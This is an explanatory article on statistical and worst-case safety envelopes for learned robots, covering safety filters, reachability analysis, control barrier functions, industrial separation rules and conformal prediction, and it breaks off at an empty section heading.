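# Statistical safety envelopes for learned robots

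## What is a safety envelope, and why give one to a learned robot?

A safety envelope is a computed set of positions, speeds or actions within which a robot may operate, whatever its main controller proposes. The word was used earlier in aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. Envelopes matter more in robotics now that the main controller is often a neural network that learned to move from recorded examples. Nobody can tell from the network's internal numbers what it will do in a situation the examples left out. Such networks can now control a robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that has a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it away on a shelf. An envelope limits what such a robot can do without requiring anyone to understand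 the network. Some envelopes are based on physics and the worst that could happen, while others are based on data and hold with a stated probability.

### One arm and one obstacle

In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Franka robot arm has to put a sponge into a basket while an obstacle blocks the direct path. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot motions, controls the arm. The network is the robot's policy, the learned program that turns observations into actions. Here an action is a small displacement of the hand plus a width for the gripper, and the policy runs fifteen times a second. The state is the set of quantities that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as the joint angles, the joint speeds and the obstacle's position. The safety envelope has to keep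 the robot out of the failure set, which contains the states that must never occur. In this task, those are the states in which the hand touches the obstacle.

A separate component, the safety filter, checks each proposed action against the envelope. In this experiment, a vision program found the obstacle in the camera image, and depth readings gave its shape. The filter approximated the obstacle by one ellipsoid and used a second to represent the hand. If a proposed action kept the two ellipsoids apart, with a margin that depended on how close they already were, the filter passed it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substituted the nearest action that met this condition.

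Sometimes no action near the proposed one is acceptable. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for an acceptable action in a fixed number of steps. If it finds none, it switches to a fallback controller designed to keep the robot safe, regardless of the task. For many robots, the fallback is to brake.

The arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs without the filter and in none with it. But with one of the two VLAs that Huang and colleagues tried, the sponge reached the basket in only 1 of 20 filtered runs, compared with 6 of 20 unfiltered ones (each with a collision on the way). The filter had pushed the hand off the route that the training examples covered, and from there the policy's actions were poor. The other VLA did about equally well with and without the filter on this task, but did worse with it on a second task, closing a drawer. Because a robot can be safe and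 still fail at its task, safety and task success need to be measured separately.

### Why good average behaviour is not enough

Huang and colleagues also tested retraining the policy on more varied demonstrations, but this did not eliminate collisions without the filter. A policy trained on demonstrations of curved and sideways routes with nothing in the way avoided collisions in 80% of runs. Another, trained on demonstrations of a human operator steering the arm around an obstacle, did no better and perhaps worse, at 65%. With obstacles unlike those in training, the figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter back in place, both policies avoided collisions in 100% of runs with both kinds of obstacle.

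This is partly due to gaps in the training examples. The original policy was trained on examples with obstacles, but none that blocked the path, so nothing in its data linked an obstacle to a detour. More data would help with that gap, but we still wouldn't know where the next one is.

A robot also makes so many movements that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but at 10,000 movements a day it still makes 100 mistakes. Getting down to one mistake a day would require 99.99%. Most of the mistakes would presumably be harmless, such as a dropped sponge or a missed grasp, but a blow to somebody's head counts the same in the 99% figure. An envelope deals only with errors that lead into the failure set and leaves the rest to the policy.

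*Physical AI*, a survey of learned robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), points out that success rates also reflect only the conditions that somebody tested. A high success rate at each stage can still leave a long task unreliable. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time once the robot reaches it, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. *The Safety Filter*, a review of safety-filter methods (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), notes that a system may fail every time in some rare condition and still look statistically safe, because that condition hardly ever comes up in the test data.

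Developers can also train the policy itself to act safely. Google DeepMind's robot models detect people who enter the working area and are designed to stop. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping is a learned behaviour and can fail for the same reasons as the robot's other learned behaviours, but it is still worth having as one layer of protection among several.

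### Keeping the envelope apart from the policy

The case for a separate component is older than learned robots. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) restates a principle from 2001 and illustrates it with sorting a list. One sorting program is fast, but nobody can prove it correct. Another is slow but has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add or delete items, and then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system runs the slow program, so the output is always right no matter how bad the fast program is.

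A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple, proven controller could still recover from the state that follows the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can handle.

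The main controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system, which needed no model of the pilot, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

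Safety envelopes are also attractive for neural networks because they do not depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking the safety component does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the main controller changes. Developers can retrain a policy every week and keep the same envelope. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the safety component should increase confidence in the whole system, but does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

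Engineers can also inspect an envelope. The rule for the sponge task covers the hand and one obstacle but not the forearm or elbow. An engineer can find this flaw in a minute by reading the rule, but finding it in the weights of a VLA would take a research project.

A separate safety component is not always simple, however. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* judges actions with a learned network, and its fallback controller is also learned. Such filters are useful in practice, but Hsu and colleagues warn that they come with no guarantees of their own. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) is stricter and deliberately puts its safety component outside the learned part of the system. Even then, the safety component tends to rely on some learning to interpret camera images. In the sponge task, the accuracy of the ellipsoid around the obstacle depends on the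 network that found the obstacle.

### Provable envelopes, circuit breakers and something in between

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, came to the idea of a safety envelope from the problem of human oversight. If a person has to approve each decision, the machine loses the speed that was the reason for using it. Manheim looked for ways to limit a system without involving a person in every decision, and described two existing methods and a new one.

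A provable envelope is possible where a system's dynamics are fully known. Manheim's example is a set of rules for self-driving cars by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. A car may follow any driving policy, so long as it stays far enough behind the car in front to stop in time even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If all cars obey the rules, they provably never collide.

A circuit breaker needs no model of the system. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when a price moves by more than a fixed amount. That limit is a rule of thumb, not based on what drives the price, so it can stop a disaster but proves very little. Manheim notes that some kinds of market failure continue despite it.

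Manheim's own proposal, the dynamic safety envelope, falls between them. Automated monitors watch for changes in conditions, the limits adjust in response, and people review unusual cases. The limits change slowly enough for people to follow, without slowing the machine itself. Manheim also noted that a regulator or an industry body could set the envelope instead of the machine's operator. In 2018, Manheim knew of no such system.

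Manheim's dynamic envelope is a sensible limit that somebody keeps up to date, but the proposal doesn't include an estimate of how often the limit will fail. Statistical envelopes are a similar compromise, with limits that come from data, and they try to attach a probability of failure to those limits.

### Position, speed and the doomed state

The simplest envelope bounds position by keeping the hand out of a region around the obstacle. That is nearly enough for a slow arm, but not for a robot with momentum, which can be free of collision now and still be certain to collide. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, imagines a robotic vehicle 2 metres from a large wall and travelling towards it at 100 km/h. No steering or braking can prevent the crash. *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision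 eventually follows, whatever path the robot takes.

The doomed states form a border around the failure set, and this border widens quickly with speed because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The envelope must exclude the doomed states as well as the collisions, so for a moving robot it has to limit both speed and position. Usually the speed limit depends on position, so that the robot can move at full speed in the open but only slowly near a wall.

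Hsu and colleagues state the condition exactly. The envelope Ω (omega) must not overlap the failure set F, and from every state in Ω, at least one available action must keep the next state in Ω. The robot can then stay inside forever by choosing such an action at each step. This is also why the fallback controller matters even when it never runs. The filter can allow a risky-looking action as long as the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards.

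Every envelope has to become a limit on actions, because the action is the only thing a filter can change. Position and speed follow from the action. At every step, the filter in the sponge task converts the rule that the ellipsoids must not meet into a limit on how far the hand may move in a given direction.

Finding some set that meets the condition is easy. In a room where nothing else moves, a robot that stands still is safe forever, though Hsu and colleagues note that it may not satisfy some customers. Making the envelope large is harder. They recall early self-driving prototypes that would take the off-ramp after failing to merge safely onto a moderately busy highway. An envelope's conservatism is the amount of safe motion it forbids, and much of the research aims to reduce it without including any doomed states.

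### What kind of promise an envelope makes

A worst-case envelope comes with the claim that the robot stays out of the failure set for every disturbance within stated bounds, such as any movement by a person up to a certain speed. The claim no longer applies if somebody exceeds that speed.

A statistical envelope comes with a weaker claim that asks for less knowledge. It allows failures, but limits their probability:

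P(the state never enters F) ≥ 1 − ε

The violation probability, ε (epsilon), is the largest chance of a violation that the designers accept. Hsu and colleagues stress that when ε is above zero, a failure can happen even though every assumption holds. They find claims of this kind suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car. Accepting some risk means the envelope can forbid less, because it has to allow only for what people do in all but a small share of cases, not for everything they could conceivably do. Methods such as conformal prediction estimate this range of behaviour from recorded data.

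A larger safety envelope generally comes with a weaker guarantee. Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues find the same trade-off in *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, although they use "safety envelope" in a different sense, to mean the range of sensor readings in which a statistical model of an aircraft wing can be trusted.

Nobody can observe ε directly, and so a second number comes in. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing tails, and tails stands for a collision. Twenty tosses give twenty heads. Perhaps the coin never lands tails. But a coin that lands tails one time in ten would also give twenty heads in a row about 12% of the time. Twenty heads therefore support the claim "tails at most 10% of the time" with a confidence of only 88%. The same tosses support the looser claim "at most 20%" with a confidence of about 99%.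 The ceiling on tails, 10% or 20%, is ε. The chance that a coin worse than the ceiling would have passed the test anyway, at most 12% or 1%, is δ (delta), and the confidence is 1 − δ. So ε describes the robot, and δ describes the test. (Usage varies: Hsu and colleagues write their formula with δ where ε stands above.)

The sponge experiment has the same form if we treat its runs as tosses of one coin. Twenty collisions without the filter and none with it leave little doubt that the filter helps. But twenty clean runs are weak evidence that the collision rate is low in absolute terms, since a true rate of 10% could plausibly produce them. Huang and colleagues had no collisions in 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles, across two tasks, two VLAs and three sets of training data. If we pool those runs, we can say with about 91% confidence that the collision rate is at most 1%, though pooling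 them is generous because the set-ups differ.

Some papers state ε for the robot's whole operation, some for a fixed stretch of time and some for each step, and the level that certification would require depends on this choice. For a policy that issues fifteen actions a second, or 54,000 an hour, an ε of one in ten thousand per action permits about five violations an hour.

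## How is an envelope computed when the physics is known?

If an engineer knows how a robot moves and how hard it can brake, they can compute an envelope without statistics. The simplest case is a robot rolling straight towards a wall.

### Braking in front of a wall

Let d be the distance to the wall, v the robot's speed and a the deceleration that its brakes can achieve. The robot needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the distance left over after an emergency stop is

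h = d − v²/(2a)

The envelope is the set of states in which h is at least zero. With d = 1 m and a = 2 m/s², h reaches zero at 2 m/s, which is therefore the speed limit one metre from the wall. At 25 cm, the limit is 1 m/s.

The simpler rule d ≥ 0 would allow states in which the robot can no longer avoid a collision. A robot 1 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s needs 2.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 2.2 m/s even with the brakes fully on. This state satisfies the simpler rule because d is 1 m, but h is −1.25 m.

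A robot that reaches the wall with any speed left cannot stay inside the envelope d ≥ 0. A robot inside the envelope h ≥ 0 can always stay there by braking fully, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate and h stays constant. For example, a robot that starts braking with h at 10 cm stops 10 cm from the wall.

Real brakes take time to engage. If that takes T seconds, the robot travels another v × T metres before it starts to slow, and a delay of 0.1 s lowers the speed limit at one metre from 2 m/s to about 1.8 m/s. Uncertainty also lowers the limit. If the floor is sometimes slippery and the deceleration could be anything from 1.5 to 2 m/s², a worst-case envelope must be computed with 1.5, and the limit without the delay falls to about 1.7 m/s.

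### Working backwards from failure

The wall example has a simple formula because it involves one obstacle, one direction of motion and one sensible action. For a robot that can steer among moving objects, usually nobody can work out the boundary of the doomed states by hand. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a numerical method for computing that boundary.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a game between two players. One player chooses the robot's controls and tries to keep it out of the failure set. The other chooses the disturbance, such as the wind or the movements of another vehicle, and tries to force the robot in. The second player can respond to each of the first player's choices immediately. The game allows this because the guarantee has to cover every possible gust, including one that happens to be the worst for whatever the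 robot does, even though real wind does not respond to the robot.

Each state x has a value V(x), which is the closest the robot will come to the failure set if both players play perfectly. A computer finds V on a grid that divides the possible states into cells:

1. In every cell, set V to the distance from the failure set, counted as negative inside it.
2. Go back one small step in time. For each action available in a cell, find the disturbance that leads to the lowest V, then take the action for which this worst outcome is best. If the result is lower than the V already in the cell, replace it.
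3. Repeat until the steps cover the period of interest.

Written as a formula, the second step is

new V(x) = min { V(x), max over u of [ min over w of V(x′) ] }

where x′ is the state that follows x under action u and disturbance w. (The usual software solves a differential equation that expresses the same rule in continuous time.) The cells that end with V at or below zero are the doomed states. All other cells form the envelope, and no larger one is possible under the same assumptions. The calculation also yields a fallback controller, because it has found the best action in every cell. For a robot moving towards a wall, V works out to be exactly the braking formula h.

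In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft have to stay at least five miles apart. The failure set contains the states in which they are closer than that. The doomed states are those from which one aircraft could force the distance below five miles, whatever the other did.

The method needs equations for how the state changes, limits on the robot's controls, limits on the disturbance and a description of the failure set. It is hard to scale because each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid cells. With 31 values per variable, four variables take about a million cells and six take almost 900 million. A Franka arm has seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, which makes 14 variables and about 8 × 10²⁰ cells. At four bytes per cell, the grid would take up three billion terabytes, and including a person would require more variables. *Learning Reachability-Based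 Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables.

Below that limit, the calculation has become very fast. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a pursuit problem with four variables and about a million cells in 16 milliseconds. On a small computer built for robots, it solved a three-variable problem 66 times a second. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours on such a calculation before the mission and then look up the stored result. A stored envelope is valid only for the conditions assumed in advance, whereas a fast solver can recompute it when the wind changes. Faster computation still adds few variables, because with 31 values per variable, a computer must be at least 31 times faster to handle one more in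 the same time.

One way around the grid, described by Bansal and colleagues, is to split some systems into smaller parts and solve each separately. Another is to approximate V with a neural network. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and Thorup, 2026) does this for problems with up to 80 variables.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

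A control barrier function works without a grid. The engineer supplies a function h that is non-negative inside the envelope and negative outside it. At each step, the safety filter accepts only actions that satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

The number γ (gamma), above 0 and at most 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that the robot may use in one step. With γ = 0.1, at least 90% of the margin is left after one step and at least 81% after two. The margin can get very small, but it cannot become negative.

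Suppose the robot is one metre from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, so that h is 0.75 m, and the policy proposes to hold that speed for the next tenth of a second. That would reduce h to 0.65 m. With γ = 0.1, the filter requires at least 0.675 m, so it brakes at about 0.46 m/s², less than a quarter of the maximum braking. With γ = 0.5, it requires only 0.375 m, so it leaves the proposed action unchanged. With γ = 1, the robot may drive up to the edge of the envelope and then brake as hard as it can. A small γ therefore makes the robot brake early and gently, but it also makes the robot travel more slowly.

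A function h is suitable only if, from every state in the envelope, at least one available action satisfies the condition. The braking formula qualifies because full braking leaves h unchanged. The plain distance d does not, for the reason given above. Finding a suitable h is the hard part for a complicated robot. Engineers can derive one from the geometry and the braking distance, or use V from a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation if the system is small enough.

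Once h exists, the filter needs only the current state and a model of how each action would change h. It can ignore distant states, so the calculation stays manageable even for an arm with many joints. However, someone must show in advance that an acceptable action exists everywhere in the envelope. Without a proof, this has to be checked state by state, which again requires the enormous grid.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that barrier functions can account for too little of the future, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers a whole stretch of future time. How much of the future a barrier function covers depends on h. The braking formula covers the motion until the end of the stop, but a function based only on the present distance does not. However, engineers typically let Hamilton-Jacobi filters act only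 near the border, so these filters intervene late.

### Speed and separation monitoring

In factories, the obstacle is often a person, who can walk towards the robot while it brakes. The industrial rule for this case is speed and separation monitoring. The robot must always be far enough from the nearest person to stop before the two could meet. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula for this protective separation distance, Sp:

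Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

For example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to brake, and it travels 0.15 m while braking.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
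| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C, Zd and Zr | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection (C), and the errors in the measured positions of the person (Zd) and the robot (Zr) | 0.20 m together |
| Sp | Total | 1.09 m |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the total. At half the speed and with the same brakes, the robot needs only 0.69 m, because it stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. The rule can therefore also serve as a speed limit that depends on distance. In this example, the robot may move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.09 m away and at 0.5 m/s when the person is 0.69 m away, and it must stand still at 0.36 m. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule this way.

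The 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that this standard sets 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2 m/s, the distance in the example grows to 1.25 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed only 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small, which halves the person's share of the distance compared with 1.6 m/s.

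The formula fits humanoid robots less well. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. Engineers cannot calculate this time from the brakes alone, but they can measure many stops and use the longest.

### From a recommendation to a binding rule

The separation formula first appeared for collaborative robots in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes most of that specification in its second part, which covers robot applications and cells (International Organization for Standardization, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts and locates the distance formulas in Annex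 L. The annex is normative, so anyone who uses the method and claims to follow the standard must apply it. Another annex sets minimum reliability levels for the safety functions.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative, because the danger depends on what the robot is doing. The standard's examples include one robot handling a hot metal bolt and another handling a box of paper tissues. As an alternative to separation, the standard permits power and force limiting, under which the robot may touch a person if the contact stays below limits for force and pressure.

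The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public and have only working adults near the robot. It does not cover consumer products, service robots in public places, or the hazards that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A humanoid that waters plants in a home is therefore outside its scope, although the physics of stopping is the same.

### The separation rule as a barrier function

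The usual separation rule assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed and that the two are closest when the robot has come to a halt. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, replaced this with a prediction of the whole stop. In the prediction, the robot carries on for its reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate, while the person keeps the acceleration that the sensors have just measured. The barrier function is

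h = (smallest predicted distance) − C

where C is the smallest distance allowed, set at 0.25 m. A person who is already slowing down therefore causes less braking than one who is speeding up. Parma and colleagues used the continuous-time form of the barrier condition, in which h may fall by at most γh per second. With their γ of 9.65 and 500 control steps a second, the robot may use up about 2% of its margin per step.

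They built two controllers on this function for a UR10e, an industrial arm. The first, a plain safety filter, picks the safe acceleration closest to the one the robot had planned, even if that takes the arm off its path. The second, a path-keeping controller, can also slow the task down, and it limits how far each joint may stray from the plan. The baseline controller used the usual separation rule, so it never left its path and could only slow down or stop. All three did the same pick-and-place work in simulation for 15,000 seconds, with the same recorded human movements.

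| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Mean path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual separation rule | 41 | 100% | Never leaves the path |
| Plain filter | 994 | 62.91% | 3.84 cm |
| Path-keeping controller | 789 | 92.91% | 1.43 cm |

The path-keeping controller's path error was 63% lower than the plain filter's. On the real arm, it was about 51% lower (1.13 cm against 2.32 cm). Both percentages compare one barrier-function controller with another, so they do not measure what barrier functions add to the industrial rule. The number of laps completed is a better measure of that. The path-keeping controller completed 19 times as many laps as the baseline and averaged 81% of the planned speed, compared with 15% for the baseline. Some of this gain comes from being able to move aside and some from a milder assumption about the person, but the experiment does not separate the two.

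Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but h repeatedly became negative in their own real-world test with a live person in front of the arm. When the person moved quickly towards the robot, h fell faster than the motors could respond, and for short periods the arm kept moving towards somebody who was already too close before it braked or backed away. The theorem behind barrier functions is sound, but it requires that an acceptable action always exists. No arm with limited motors can meet that requirement if the person may accelerate in any way they like. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger C, which would lose some of the speed they gained.

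### What worst-case assumptions cost

A worst-case envelope keeps enough space free for a person walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, even though most people nearby are not doing this. Many workplaces go further and fix a single robot speed. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, this speed typically has to be low enough for the most restrictive collision that could happen there, so the robot works slowly even when nobody is around.

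Where the robot does respond to people, it often stops unnecessarily. A passer-by crossing the edge of the monitored area causes the same stop as somebody reaching for the gripper. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that a driverless delivery vehicle also causes this stop, because the usual sensors cannot tell it from a person. They propose using thermal cameras to recognise people, so that the robot can keep a shorter distance from machines. A robot that can only slow down along a fixed path stops repeatedly when somebody works close by, so Tonola and colleagues let it replan its path around the person. They report efficiency gains of up to 60% over standard approaches.

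In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) tried to make robot cells more efficient by adjusting the size of the monitored area. A large area gives the robot room to stop, so it can work fast, but people often walk into the area and interrupt the work. Shrinking the area reduces these interruptions but forces the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

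Bajrami and colleagues therefore put a camera in two working factory cells and recorded where people went over several shifts. Their software replayed these movements against each possible area and counted the stops that area would have caused. It then picked the area that would lose the least working time to stops and slower motion. In one cell, this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average. Two cells are too few to say what other factories would gain, and the researchers could not find more companies willing to take part. Changing a safety concept that has already passed its acceptance test means repeating the risk assessment, and a 9% gain was not enough to make that attractive.

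The recordings only affect the choice between areas that already satisfy the separation formula, and the formula still assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s. A safety engineer reviews each proposal before anyone adopts it. If the camera miscounts, the factory may end up with an inefficient area, but the installed protection still works. This caution limits the benefit, because the largest term in the formula stays the same however people behave.

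That term is not a true worst case either. A person running at 4 m/s covers 1.6 m in the 0.4 s the example robot needs to stop, which is more than the entire separation distance. The standard speed is a convention about which behaviour to guard against, and although it is not cautious enough for people who run, it is too cautious for nearly everyone else.

Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans* that fixed safety zones are often larger and last longer than necessary, because planners had no way of knowing where people were. They propose a small zone that moves with each person. If the system loses track of somebody, the zone grows to cover the places that person could have reached. They also considered a more flexible version that weighs how likely each place is, but they do not currently recommend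 it because it would protect people less well. They assumed the probabilities in their simulation, where pedestrians try to walk straight ahead 75% of the time, rather than deriving them from recordings of real people.

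## How can recorded behaviour set the distance to people and obstacles?

In two seconds, a person walking at the standard 1.6 m/s could reach any point within 3.2 m, an area that would fill most rooms. A program trained on enough recordings can usually predict people's positions much more closely than that. An engineer needs to know how wrong the prediction is likely to be before basing an envelope on it. Conformal prediction is a way to work this out from recorded cases.

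### From recorded errors to a distance

Suppose a delivery robot shares a hospital corridor with pedestrians. Its predictor is a neural network that takes a person's last few positions and outputs where they will be at each of the next 20 time steps, a tenth of a second apart. The engineers record people walking in the corridor, train the predictor on some of the recordings and set the rest aside as calibration data. (This division is the "split" in split conformal prediction.) They then do the following:

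1. Run the predictor on each of the N calibration recordings and measure how far the predicted position is from the actual one at every time step.
2. Keep only the largest error from each recording. This is the recording's score.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the miscoverage rate α and take the score with rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this distance C.

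When the robot meets a new person, it predicts their path and draws a circle of radius C around each predicted position. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this series of circles a tube. The person stays inside the tube at all 20 steps with probability at least 1 − α.

With N = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score, or the fifth largest. If that score is 0.6 m, the robot has to avoid a tube 1.2 m wide.

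With too few recordings, the rank is higher than the number of scores. For N = 18, the formula gives 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. By convention, the distance is then infinite, so no position is allowed for the robot. Using the largest of the 18 scores instead would cover a new person with a probability of only 18/19, or 94.7%, which is below the required 95%. In general, N must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 recordings for α = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

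### Why the ranking works

The recipe contains no model of how people walk, and it works with any predictor. It relies on a simple fact about ranks.

The new person's score and the 99 old ones make 100 scores. If nothing sets the new case apart from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. If it is, at most 94 old scores lie below it, so it is no larger than C, the 95th smallest old score. The new person's largest error is then at most C, and they stay inside the tube. Ties can only raise this probability.

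Exchangeability is the assumption that nothing sets the new case apart from the calibration cases, so putting them all in a different order would not change their joint probability. Independent recordings from the same population satisfy it, but dependent cases can too. For example, the cards in a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though drawing one ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

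Engineers can break exchangeability without noticing. If they calibrate on the recordings that trained the predictor, the errors come out too small because the predictor was fitted to those recordings. They also break it if they treat every time step as a separate case. The 20 errors from one person rise and fall together, so 99 recordings do not supply 1,980 independent errors. Recordings from quiet mornings do not represent visiting hours. Ordinary split conformal prediction sets C once and, as *CoCoNav* (2026) notes, is not designed to track errors that change over time.

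The claim holds even with a bad predictor, however. A program that always predicts that people will stand still would have large errors on the calibration recordings too, so C might be about 3 m. The robot would then hardly be able to use the corridor.

### What the 95% averages over

The 95% applies to the whole procedure, from recording 99 people to meeting one more. If many hospitals each did this once, the new person would stay inside the tube in at least 95% of them on average. At any one hospital, the chance that a new person stays inside is often a couple of percentage points higher or lower, because it depends on the 99 recordings that hospital happened to collect.

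The guarantee also averages over situations. Suppose 4% of people in the corridor turn abruptly into a doorway, and the tube misses all of them but contains everybody else. The coverage is 96%, so the guarantee holds, yet a robot parked beside the doorway would mostly meet the people the tube misses. Engineers can calibrate separately for people near doorways, but they then need at least 19 recordings of that situation, and they have to think of it in advance.

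### Covering a path of 20 steps

Scoring each recording by its largest error is one way to cover a whole path. The other is to calibrate each time step separately and divide the 5% among the steps, as *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) does. Each of the 20 steps then gets a miscoverage rate of 0.25%. The probability of a miss at one or more steps is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 5%.

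Dividing the 5% among the steps, at a rate of 0.25% per step, requires at least 399 recordings, while whole-path scoring requires only 19. With exactly 399 recordings, the radius at each step is the largest error that occurred there.

With separate radii, the region is narrow a tenth of a second ahead and wide two seconds ahead, which is appropriate because errors grow with time. But the sum counts the same mistake many times, because somebody who turns unexpectedly at step 8 is also off the predicted path at most of the later steps. The true coverage is therefore usually well above 95%, so the later circles are larger than they need to be.

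Whole-path scoring avoids this repeated counting, but it gives every step the same radius. The largest error usually occurs near the end of the path, so the radius is 0.6 m even a tenth of a second ahead, when a person walking at 1.6 m/s can have moved only 16 cm. One remedy is to divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step before picking the largest. Multiplying the calibrated bound by each step's typical error then gives a radius that grows with time, and the method still needs only 19 recordings. The typical errors have to come from the training recordings, because using the calibration recordings twice would break exchangeability.

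### Planning around the region

The robot's planner needs a rule about distances. Let b be the clearance that the robot should keep from the person's actual position. The planner must then satisfy, at every step,

distance from the robot to the predicted position ≥ b + C

If the robot stays at least b + C from the person's predicted position, and the prediction is wrong by at most C, the robot is at least b from the person. With b = 0.5 m and C = 0.6 m, the robot stays at least 1.1 m from the predicted position. The same rule works with a different C for each step.

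Lindemann and colleagues put this rule into a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again with a fresh prediction. Replanning helps because the region for the next step is always small. They prove that the robot keeps its clearance throughout with the chosen probability, as long as the planner finds an acceptable path every time and the robot's movements do not change how people walk.

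Their first test used simulated pedestrians in groups of three. They trained the predictor on 2,000 recordings, calibrated it on another 2,000 and divided the allowed 5% failure rate among 20 steps. The pedestrians stayed inside the regions at every step in 498 of 500 new recordings, or 99.6%, compared with the required 95%. Much of the difference probably comes from the repeated counting described above.

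The second test, in the driving simulator CARLA, had a car cross a junction with four pedestrians. Its clearance was too small in 1 of 100 runs. If the true rate were 5%, a result this good would come up only about 4% of the time, so the rate was probably lower. The controller in the test differed slightly from the one in the theorem, although Lindemann and colleagues write that the result confirms their theorem. They divided the 5% among 30 steps, although a run had 60, because they had only 1,500 calibration recordings. For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius computed at any point in the run. They also let the planner break the distance rule, with a penalty, when it could not find an acceptable path. A planner that had to fix the whole 30-second route in advance could not find one.

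### A filter for a learned policy

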